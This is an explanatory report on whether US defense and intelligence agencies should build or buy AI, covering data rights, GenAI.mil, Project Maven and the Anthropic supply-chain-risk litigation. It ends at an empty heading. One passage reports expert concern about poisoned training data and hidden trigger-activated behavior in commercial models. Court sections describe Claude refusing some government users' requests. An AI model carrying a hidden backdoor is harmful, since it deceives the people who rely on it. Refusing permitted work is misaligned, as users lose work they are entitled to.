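# Should the Pentagon and US intelligence agencies build their own AI or buy it from commercial firms?

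## What it means to build or buy a military AI system

The US military and intelligence agencies rely mainly on commercial firms for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War) awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025). Seven months later the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over the limits the company placed on military use of its model. The break added urgency to the older question of whether the government should own the AI it depends on or keep buying it.

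The Pentagon's leaders lean toward buying. Doug Matty, its chief digital and AI officer at the time of the awards, said that commercial products would speed up the military's use of advanced AI. But the Pentagon's own acquisition office has advised programs to plan for keeping AI systems running without the original contractor. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, has proposed a middle course, a marketplace where military users could choose among competing models.

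### The layers of a system

An AI system has several layers, and an agency can own some and rent others. A hypothetical example is a tool that condenses written reports from drone surveillance into a one-page summary for an analyst.

For data, the tool needs the drone reports, some past summaries that analysts have approved, and the enormous body of text from which the model first learned language. It also needs computing power, meaning chips and the data centers that house them. The core of the tool is the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. Application software fetches the reports, passes them to the model, displays the result and keeps a log. Someone has to test the tool, ideally on reports for which analysts have already agreed on a good summary. All of this requires staff who understand it well enough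 to notice when it goes wrong.

Agencies already use AI systems whose parts have different owners. US defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in November 2024 through the data analytics company Palantir, according to the lawyer Roland Trope in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026). Anthropic supplied the model weights, Palantir supplied the platform, and the government supplied the classified information. Even an agency that rents nearly everything can keep its own test set, which it can use to check a vendor's claims and judge a replacement.

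### Four arrangements

The weights are the hardest layer to replace, and most of the debate over building or buying is about who holds them. An agency can get a model in four ways.

An agency can rent an AI model through a vendor's cloud. The model's weights stay on servers that the vendor or a cloud partner runs. The agency's software sends each drone report to those servers and receives a summary. The servers may be on a closed network for classified work, but the agency still does not control any copy of the model.

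An agency can license a vendor's weights and run them on government machines. The vendor hands over a copy, and the licence sets out what the agency may do with it. AI companies have reason to resist this. Trope describes the model as the "crown jewel" that developers prefer to keep as a black box. George Mason University's *Implementing Responsible AI* (2022) found that handing over source code, proprietary datasets or software architecture to anyone is far outside the norm for commercial AI firms.

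The agency can adapt an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody may download, run and modify under a licence. It would fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to suit it to a task. For the drone tool, that data might be a few thousand old reports paired with analysts' summaries of them.

Or it can train its own model from scratch, which means gathering the text, paying for the computing and having its own staff or a contractor's produce the weights. The table shows how the drone tool would fare under each arrangement.

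| Arrangement | Who can read the reports | Who can change the model | Who can limit its use | If the vendor leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through a vendor's cloud | The agency, and the cloud's operators unless contracts and technical controls keep them out | The vendor | The vendor, by contract and by technical controls; the agency, by its own rules | Summaries stop until the agency connects another model |
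| Vendor's licensed weights on government machines | The agency | The agency, if the licence allows it | The vendor, by licence and by how it trained the model; the agency | The tool keeps running while the licence lasts, without updates |
| Adapted open-weight model | The agency | The agency | The agency, within the publisher's licence | The tool keeps running, and the agency handles its upkeep |
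| Government-trained model | The agency, and any contractor it admits | The agency | The agency, within the law | No model vendor to lose, though losing a key contractor could hurt as much |

The largest practical difference is between the top two rows. A vendor that runs the model can cut off access, but once it hands over a working copy that it can't disable remotely, it has to go to court to enforce its terms. The agency in the second row may still have no legal right to change the model, and a model that nobody can change loses value. If the drones get new sensors and the reports take a new form, the summaries may get worse until someone retrains the model.

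### The rights a contract gives

An agency that holds a copy of an AI system may be physically able to use it in ways the contract doesn't permit. The Pentagon's *Intellectual Property Guidebook for DoD Acquisition* (2025) explains that the creator of software normally remains its owner and the government gets a licence, even when the government has paid the full cost.

The broadest standard licence, called unlimited rights, lets the government use, modify and release the software for any purpose, and let others do the same. Government purpose rights let the government use the software and share it with other contractors, but only for government purposes. They become unlimited rights after a set period, normally five years. Restricted rights are narrower and generally bar the Pentagon from passing the software to a competitor of the firm that wrote it.

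The government's rights in software depend by default on who paid for its development. Full government funding brings unlimited rights, shared funding brings government purpose rights, and private funding brings restricted rights. This test does not apply to commercial products, which include frontier models. According to SamSearch's *FAR 27.405-3*, a summary of the general federal rule, agencies generally take commercial software under the vendor's customary licence, unless that licence conflicts with federal law or fails to meet the government's needs. A Pentagon office that wants more rights than the vendor's other customers get has to negotiate for them.

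The agency also has to require delivery. The Pentagon's guidebook calls rights "useless without delivery", because a right to use software does not oblige the contractor to send it. Burr & Forman's *DoD Updates Guidance on Acquisition of Contractor Technical Data* describes a related distinction in the Pentagon's data manual between access (looking remotely at files in a contractor's repository) and delivery (moving them into government custody). If the agency pays a vendor to fine-tune a rented model on the drone reports but never orders a copy of the result, it will have nothing to run when the vendor leaves, whatever rights it holds.

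The Pentagon has made the mistake of buying some weapons without securing enough data rights. This led to vendor lock-in, in which a buyer depends on a supplier because switching would take too much time or money or sacrifice too much capability. Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, that such dependence can raise costs and lengthen repairs.

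Anthropic's July 2025 contract fell outside the standard scheme because it was a two-year prototype "other transaction agreement", a flexible kind of contract to which the usual procurement regulations do not apply. According to the DoD guidebook, the funding test grants no rights automatically under such an agreement, so the parties must write every right into it. If the technology later moves into a standard contract, money spent under the earlier agreement does not count as government funding. The Pentagon could therefore pay for a good deal of development without gaining any default rights to the result.

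### Why models fit the categories badly

Lawyers drew up these categories for computer code and engineering data, and model weights don't closely resemble either. The Pentagon's procurement regulation defines software as programs, source code, algorithms and related material that would let someone reproduce the program, and it excludes databases. A file of weights holds billions of numbers that no programmer wrote. It is arguably software, since the model cannot run without it, but it is also arguably closer to a database, since it is a very large table of values that a fairly short program reads.

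The label matters because commercial licences protect databases less securely than software. Law360's *How Govt AI Protections May Affect Contractors Data Rights* notes that civilian agencies' minimum rights in a database would likely override a commercial licence. The Pentagon's rules protect vendors more, but still let the department seek greater rights if a contractor modifies a commercial dataset while performing the contract. A vendor that cleans up its training data specifically for the drone tool might therefore weaken its rights to that data, which gives it a reason to keep its best data out of the project.

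Fine-tuned versions are harder still. A company might spend a fortune training a model, and the Pentagon might then pay for two weeks of fine-tuning. Under a standard noncommercial contract, officials would apply the funding test to the smallest part of the system that they can practicably separate from the rest. Full fine-tuning leaves no such part because it changes the weights that the company paid to train. Some methods instead store the changes in a small separate file, called an adapter. The government could hold broad rights in the adapter, but it does nothing without the original weights. The Pentagon's guidebook uses the term "Swiss cheese" data rights for systems with privately owned gaps like this, and warns that the gaps often force the government back to the original supplier.

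The vendor may have a stronger argument under the procurement rules, which let a commercial product remain commercial after a "minor modification". That term covers changes of a type that sellers customarily offer in the commercial market, and AI companies offer fine-tuning to ordinary business customers. A model tuned on secret drone reports might therefore still count as a commercial product under the vendor's licence, even though no commercial customer could use it. The Pentagon could answer that the secret data had changed the model's purpose, but the vendor has to meet only one of the definition's two tests, and customary practice is easier to show.

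### The August 2025 guidance

The Pentagon's acquisition office addressed some of this on August 25, 2025, six weeks after the four contracts, in a supplement to its guidebook called *Intellectual Property Strategies for Artificial Intelligence Programs*. The fifteen-page document, which Trope quotes and analyses, lists possible program objectives. The first is "Sustainment without contractor dependence or vendor lock." Others include retraining models on new data, letting the government or outside partners modify a system, and transferring it to other platforms or to allies.

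The supplement classes weights and other learned parameters as "model data", which it ties to the ability to maintain a model, retrain it and modify its behavior. A program that expects to retrain a model or move it between platforms should plan how to secure rights to the training data, weights and supporting documentation. Officials should negotiate these rights rather than rely on a standard category to cover them. In 2022, George Mason University similarly recommended custom licences that would balance the Pentagon's need for access against the companies' wish to protect their property.

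The supplement refers to retraining nine times, but Trope finds that its passages on programs that "will retrain models" don't specify whether the developer, the Pentagon, or a rival contractor would do it. A developer that would gladly retrain its own model each year might refuse to bid if the contract let a competitor open it up. The supplement acknowledges that programs may buy AI as a service and that this adds complexity. Trope concludes more plainly that the government may be unable to do anything to a rented model directly unless the contract gives it access.

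Trope also suspects that the phrase about modifying behavior reflects a wish to escape limits a developer has negotiated. The text only weakly supports that reading. The same list mentions maintenance first, and any retraining changes a model's behavior, including retraining the drone tool to handle a new report format. Still, a company's lawyers have to consider what a right would permit as well as why an official asked for it.

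Older software policy helps with the layers around the model. Under the Pentagon's rules for software programs, reproduced in DAU's *IP Strategy*, managers should negotiate, as far as practicable, for periodic delivery of source code, build tools, datasets and test results. The list does not name model weights, but it ends with any other elements needed to operate the software, which could include them. Periodic delivery matters more for AI than for most software because a delivered copy quickly becomes outdated. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, question whether the Pentagon's buying procedures can keep pace with systems that depend on changing data and models.

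### Which federal AI rules reach the Pentagon

National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026) describes defense AI contracting as existing defense rules on data rights, cybersecurity, export controls and supply chains, applied to a new technology. Military AI has no separate procurement code, but the government has begun to write AI buying rules for federal agencies in general.

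In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies, in memorandum M-25-22, to guard against vendor lock-in, partly by seeking data and models they could move to another supplier. It also told them to bar vendors from using non-public government data to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. The memorandum covers the Pentagon but exempts AI that is part of a national security system. Under federal law, these include systems that involve intelligence activities, weapons or the command of forces, so the drone tool would almost certainly be exempt. The memorandum would probably cover a chatbot that helps a Pentagon office with routine personnel paperwork.

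The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that many agencies share, has drafted its own AI clause as part of an overhaul of how it buys large language models. Contractors told Robles (2026, *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms*) that the July draft was better than the previous one but still needed work; they had until August 3 to comment. A clause like this would bind vendors on GSA's own contracts, including when a Pentagon office orders through one of them. It would not automatically apply to agreements the Pentagon negotiates itself, such as those it made with the four AI companies in 2025.

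## The case for buying from commercial firms

Leading AI companies spend far more on models than the Pentagon can. They also release new versions faster than a military program can, and they employ most of the people who know how to train a frontier model. Supporters of buying therefore argue that the government should buy the model and build only what is specific to defense, such as software that retrieves classified drone reports and logs who reads the model's summaries of them.

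Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a "commercial first" approach in November 2025. Officials must look first for a commercial product, then for a way to modify one, and develop something new only if both fail (Green, 2026, *The Make-or-Buy Line has Moved*). This preference covers applications as well as models.

### Who makes the argument

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018, made this argument in its 2021 final report. It urged the Pentagon to "embrace proven commercial AI applications" to save labor and money (quoted in SparkGov's *Key Takeaways From the NSCAI's Final Report on Artificial Intelligence*). But in *Technical Talent in Government*, a chapter of the same report, the commission rejected the idea that agencies should manage projects and data and "outsource all development."

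In the same chapter, the commission accepted that the government cannot match private salaries, but it did not think pay was the biggest obstacle to hiring. It said technologists stayed away because they expected, too often correctly, to lack modern tools and meaningful work. If that is right, the government is partly responsible for the shortage of talent. The commission proposed specialist digital corps inside agencies and a national academy for civilian technologists.

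The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which carried on the commission's work, applied the argument to language models. SCSP's *Department of Defense Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence* says the government would struggle to develop a leading model, and that the Pentagon could spend far less by acquiring or adapting technology from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta. SCSP still wanted a version tailored to defense, which the military could fine-tune without sending information to an uncleared commercial model. It also wanted dedicated careers for troops who can evaluate and build AI tools.

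Think tanks have made related arguments. *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, from the Center for a New American Security, starts from the private sector's leading role in frontier AI and looks for ways to align commercial incentives with national security. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, expects commercial model developers to become a critical part of the defense industry if the Pentagon adopts generative AI widely. It is less supportive of proprietary products, and finds preliminary evidence that open models could give the Pentagon more suppliers and easier upkeep.

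The Defense Innovation Unit, which the Pentagon opened in Silicon Valley in 2015, publishes military problems, invites companies to propose commercial solutions, and pays for prototypes. A successful prototype can go into production without another competition. This method works only if the unit's staff can tell a good proposal from a weak one. Wharton's Mack Institute considers the unit an effective coordinator for programs such as Thunderforge, which applies commercial AI to military planning. It also cautions that cohesion is hard to maintain. After an earlier joint effort to link military networks, the Army, Navy and Air Force each started their own project.

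Several of these advocates have ties to companies that would sell the AI. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the NSCAI. Its members included Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon Web Services, according to FedScoop. SCSP lists Schmidt among its advisers and says major model companies helped inform its work on generative AI.

### Palantir's lawsuit and the companies that profit

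Some companies and investors have a more direct stake. Palantir and Anduril, which makes drones and military software, develop products with private money and sell them to the Pentagon. Founders Fund, the venture capital firm of Palantir co-founder Peter Thiel, backs both. Scale AI also sells AI to the military. Its paper *Agentic Warfare* asks the Pentagon to publish how often it uses its faster methods of buying software and how many programs still use traditional ones.

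CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026) reports that venture firms have bet that the Pentagon would move multibillion-dollar programs into fields where start-ups have an advantage, and that they complain it hasn't yet done so at scale. Its author, Joshua Marcuse, also has a stake, as director of defense strategy at Google Public Sector.

Palantir took the argument to court in June 2016. The Army had invited bids to develop a new version of its Distributed Common Ground System, which soldiers use to combine and search intelligence. Palantir already sold software that it said could do much of the job, but it could not offer this finished product because the bids had to be for development work.

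The case depended on the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994, which requires agencies to research the market before they ask for bids and find out whether a commercial product could meet their needs, with modifications if necessary. As far as practicable, they must also write their requirements so that commercial products can compete. The US Court of Federal Claims ruled in October 2016 that the Army had not properly investigated whether a commercial product could meet its needs, and barred it from awarding the contract until it did. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2018, and in 2019 the Army chose Palantir over Raytheon to supply part of the system.

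The ruling gave commercial vendors a way to sue when a program does not consider their products. It does not require an agency to buy a commercial product that does not meet its needs, and the court did not decide whether Palantir's software was cheaper or better. The act governs purchases, so it probably leaves government staff free to write software themselves.

### How far the money argument goes

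Green, an Army acquisition officer, notes that the leading model companies raised a net $178 billion in new venture funding in the first quarter of 2026. That is about three times the $58.5 billion the Pentagon requested for all of fiscal 2027 for AI and for its effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services.

The $178 billion and $58.5 billion figures measure different things. The companies have raised their money but not necessarily spent it, and some will go toward serving customers rather than training models. The Pentagon's $58.5 billion covers much besides models, so the amount it could spend on training one is much smaller. Even allowing generously for these differences, the Pentagon could not keep pace with several frontier companies at once on that budget.

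But the comparison leaves out the cost of a smaller model built for one military task. The Mack Institute notes that smaller models take less data and investment to build than the leading ones. The drone tool has one narrow job, so it might not need anything close to a frontier model. Corrigan (2024), in *America goes all-in on Big AI*, warned that the government's focus on frontier models could leave it reliant on costly systems that use a lot of resources.

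Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's current AI chief, has a similar worry about running costs. He said in September 2026 that the department lacked computing capacity and should choose models of the right size for each job (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). The department need not build smaller models itself, since companies sell them too.

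The cost argument for buying is even weaker for applications. Green took part in an Army pilot that gave a few hundred people AI coding agents and a computing environment that had already passed security review. Over two weekends, he built a searchable collection of procurement laws and policies equivalent to about 60,000 pages. The work took less than 20 hours of his attention and about $1,700 in model fees. Using a standard government costing method, he estimates that a contractor would have charged between $840,000 and $1.2 million.

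The comparison somewhat overstates the new method's savings, because the $1,700 excludes Green's time and the cost of the environment, and the larger figure is an estimate for a prototype that nobody put out to bid. But the gap is wide enough that the new method would still be cheaper after large corrections. Green concludes that the military should buy models and computing infrastructure but write nearly all of its own applications.

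That puts him at odds with the policy he set out to discuss and with companies that sell applications. Marcuse sees the same pressure from the vendor's side, reporting in the CNAS essay that agents built by GenAI.mil users are already disrupting some defense start-ups. But Marcuse wants the government to rely less on its own isolated data centers and buy more of the commercial infrastructure that applications run on, which Google sells.

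### The chatbots the military built

The Air Force and Army have each built a chatbot, which gives some evidence on speed. The Air Force Research Laboratory launched NIPRGPT in June 2024 on the military's unclassified network. In the launch statement, the laboratory's chief information officer, Alexis Bonnell, called it a bridge for use while larger commercial tools went through security review. More than 80,000 people tried it within three months and about 700,000 by the end, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. The Air Force closed it on December 31, 2025 to make way for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon platform that gives its workforce access to commercial models.

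Some AI companies had complained that the Air Force was wasting time and money on NIPRGPT when they could already sell it a similar product. The Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks in April 2025 over concerns about cybersecurity and data handling.

The Army began developing CamoGPT in the fall of 2023 and released it to users the following spring. By August 2025 it had 75,000 users and a team of a few service members and five contractors, according to Comanse (2025) in *Army Intelligence*. Unlike NIPRGPT, it could handle classified data on the military's secret network. The Army kept it after GenAI.mil arrived, but as a research tool for testing AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps for a user. The Army had also opened a separate workspace for everyday work with more than 23 industry models, according to DefenseScoop's *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out*.

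Neither service appears to have trained the model inside its chatbot. A CamoGPT engineer told Comanse that the team hosted published models from companies such as Meta, Google and Mistral. The Air Force never disclosed what NIPRGPT ran on, but Air & Space Forces Magazine describes it as using customized versions of publicly available models, reportedly including Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, later called the earlier tools "homebrew, bespoke models," but the services mostly built the software around the models. Their record is therefore weak evidence of whether the military could train a competitive model.

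The commercial case is mixed on who can deliver a working tool first. The Air Force had a chatbot in service for about eighteen months before GenAI.mil opened in December 2025. Commercial firms had better models throughout, but their products had to clear military security rules. Once the Pentagon decided to hurry, GenAI.mil debuted only 54 days after the order to launch it, according to Marcuse. It opened with a version of Gemini that Google offered to government customers.

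Other vendors took longer to reach GenAI.mil. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on February 9 that ChatGPT would be added. In June, Kelley and Konkel's *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (2026) reported a new launch date of early July, which also slipped. ChatGPT went live on August 31, after what Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) describes as months of security testing. xAI's Grok became available the same day.

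A vendor already on the platform can deliver updates much faster. On May 19, 2026, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash to the public and the Pentagon simultaneously, which Marcuse calls unprecedented. A military team that trained its own model would have struggled to match that. The speed argument is therefore strongest for the model itself, once a vendor has passed review. An application built in-house can still arrive sooner if it is easier to approve, though Green says the military's own developers also usually wait 6 to 18 months for security authorization.

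### What the user numbers measure

GenAI.mil grew quickly, passing one million users by the time OpenAI's plans became public and reaching almost 1.7 million by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In September Mazol gave the same total and estimated that about 500,000 people used it nearly every day, compared with roughly 80,000 users of generative AI in the department when the second Trump administration began.

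That starting figure overstates how much of the growth came from the commercial platform. NIPRGPT alone went on to reach 700,000 people before GenAI.mil replaced it, and many of them presumably moved to the new platform. The later figures are also hard to reconcile. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports an official's weekly count that exceeds the all-time total of users Mazol gave that same week. The officials may have been counting different things.

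User counts don't measure usefulness either. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports one official's account of a rule that staff must run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The official wanted to force people to learn, which may be sensible, but everyone who follows the rule counts as a user whether or not their work improves.

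Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer could replace four hours on government systems. On GenAI.mil, the official could not connect other software to the models, build agents or use the tool inside an email inbox. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reported that users had already built more than 100,000 agents, so this official may have lacked access or wanted something more capable than the platform's simple agent builder. The ChatGPT version that arrived in August centers on chat, files, projects and customized assistants, with other features to follow, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

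Buying a frontier model doesn't guarantee that staff get what the company's ordinary customers get. Much of a model's value comes from its connections to files, email and other software, and on a military network someone has to build and approve those connections no matter who made the model.

### What the intelligence agencies build and buy

The intelligence agencies also combine their own tools with commercial models. The CIA built Osiris, a chatbot that summarizes unclassified and publicly or commercially available information for analysts across the agencies. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, told the Associated Press in 2024 that Osiris used models from several commercial providers, which he would not name.

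The agencies have also bought access to commercial AI for secret material. In May 2024, six months before the agencies began using Claude, Microsoft made OpenAI's GPT-4 available to them on a cloud cut off from the internet. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, now wants access to "all" AI models, according to a top official (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

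US Cyber Command, the military command that works most closely with the NSA, is similarly piloting commercial AI while building infrastructure that lets its operators switch models, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). These organizations have not given up commercial models so far, even though secrecy gives them a good reason to control the software that handles their data.

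### Can the buyer judge what it buys?

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) urged the Pentagon to embrace commercial AI, but it also raised the most serious objection to relying on it. It warned that agencies that depend solely on contractors for digital expertise will lose the ability to make good purchasing decisions without them. Those agencies would then get most of their advice about a product from the company selling it.

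The Pentagon appears to have been poorly prepared to buy AI. The GAO reported in June 2023 that it had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI, though many of its offices were already doing so, and recommended that the department and the military services write some. The August 2025 supplement on intellectual property fills part of that gap, but officials also need to know whether a model works. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* finds that the Pentagon lacks standardized, comprehensive safety tests for AI and so risks buying models that underperform or introduce vulnerabilities.

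Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, applied this objection to the four contracts of July 2025. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Khlaaf argued that proper testing usually takes much longer than the Pentagon had allowed. The department had also recently halved the office that oversees operational testing. Khlaaf considers commercial models a greater security threat than models built for military purposes. An attacker could plant false material in the web data a company trains on, or give a model hidden behavior that only a particular trigger sets off. If the Pentagon fine-tunes a model on secret data, an outsider might be able to extract some of it from the model's answers.

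A defense official told DefenseScoop that the department would assess the models' risks during prototyping and manage them throughout their use. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 goes further, stating that moving too slowly is now more dangerous than moving imperfectly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argues that AI could draft contracts in hours rather than weeks and flag maintenance problems early, benefits that delay would postpone. The Atlantic Council has proposed a marketplace where units could learn about models by using them. Units would pay for what they use, score the models, and be free to leave at the end of any month.

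This is a reasonable answer for routine paperwork, where a user can spot a bad draft and try another model. It is much weaker for intelligence analysis or military planning, where an error may stay hidden until someone acts on it, and user scores would not reveal a planted trigger. Khlaaf doubts that the two kinds of work can be cleanly separated, because small mistakes in administrative work can affect operational decisions. Caleb Withers of CNAS expects the tools to be widely useful, but he warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* that they can be quite unreliable and that users may trust them too much.

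Models built in-house would still need testing, and a department that can't evaluate a purchased model would probably have trouble evaluating its own. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI center, wants companies to share their internal test results and the government to be able to run its own tests. The NSA is already taking a key role in a voluntary government program for testing models, according to DiMolfetta. Shanahan told DefenseScoop that the government could do far more if vendors also handed over their model weights, but Anthropic told the outlet that it does not share its weights.

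## Dependence on vendors and the limits they set

A buyer may depend on a vendor because switching would cost too much, a problem called vendor lock-in. It may also depend on a vendor that can refuse to sell, restrict how the buyer uses the product, or change it in the next version. Careful contracts and spare money reduce lock-in, but they help less against a refusal when only a few companies can make the product. Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for finding targets with AI, mainly illustrates lock-in, and the dispute with Anthropic illustrates refusal.

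### Project Maven and the cost of leaving

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 with Google as its main industry partner. Google withdrew a year later, after thousands of its employees protested against the work. Palantir quickly took over the contract, according to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026), and Microsoft, Amazon and the computer vision company Clarifai also joined the project.

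Google's exit did little lasting harm to the program because other companies wanted the work. Replacing Palantir would be harder. Its Maven Smart System, the command and targeting software that grew out of the program, has helped the military carry out strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. The system holds data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web, and the AI tools that use it to recommend targets. A new supplier would have to move the data and tools and retrain users while operations continued.

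Toh and Mullins object that Palantir owns the system and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers paid for its development. Contractors normally keep title to their software, so ownership alone proves little. The Pentagon's right to give the code to another company to maintain is what matters, and that depends partly on who paid to develop it.

Palantir maintains, as it did in its 2016 lawsuit against the Army, that it sells a commercial product built with its own money. The complaint about public money is therefore probably fair for features Palantir built specially for Maven, but doubtful for the older software underneath. If the whole system counts as commercial, who paid for it matters much less.

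Lock-in also affects cloud computing. Toh and Mullins link to a report that the Navy could not move one of its cloud systems off Microsoft's Azure without rebuilding it. The Pentagon once planned to buy much of its cloud computing from a single company under JEDI, a contract worth up to $10 billion that it awarded to Microsoft in 2019. Amazon sued, and in 2021 the Pentagon cancelled JEDI in favor of a contract shared among several companies.

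### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model would identify a target and launch a strike. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the military used the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

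In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked for a contract term allowing "any lawful use" of the model. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Amodei also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

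When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but said that the Pentagon had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier on national security grounds. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

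Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense.

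Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and Anthropic received it the following day. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two statutes

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. Section 3252 of the military procurement code covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" an information technology product to deny or disrupt its use.

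Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on August 27, 2026, and set aside the designation under section 3252. Lin found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon had justified the designation with a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. But the evidence showed that a deployed Claude model does not change, and that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

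On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, relied on Anthropic's admission that it trains restrictions into Claude, and noted that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A dispute over Claude's role in a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed.

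Lin had interpreted similar evidence differently. The refusals that the government cited in California occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial Claude rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. According to media reports in the court record, the operation was the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's part in it. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

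Katsas had a better argument about future models. Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and the military cannot keep using an old one indefinitely. At the hearing in May, he said that AI three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Lin pointed out that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before approving it, and that the government had not explained why this was not enough. Testing would probably reveal a model that refuses common military tasks, but it could easily miss a refusal that occurs only in rare situations. The risk Katsas described is therefore real, but it exists with any model that an outside company trains.

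The appeals judges also disagreed about motive. The majority held that whether the 2018 act applies depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." Judge Karen Henderson dissented, concluding that the act did not cover Anthropic because Congress was concerned with subversion by deceptive means, and a company that openly enforces the limits in its contract does not fit that description. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, sets out both readings. The phrase "any person" supports the majority's reading, while the statute's use of "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously" supports Henderson's.

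The two courts' readings of the statutes were compatible, but they disagreed about the Constitution. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. On the constitutional questions, Lin found direct evidence of retaliation in Hegseth's post about Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and in Michael's complaints about its dealings with the press. The appeals court's majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that a chance to respond after the exclusion satisfied the Constitution.

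Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that an American company now gets less procedural protection than suspected foreign terrorist groups (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). As of November 20, the court had not announced a decision. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the designation under the 2018 act stands.

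### Who should set the limits

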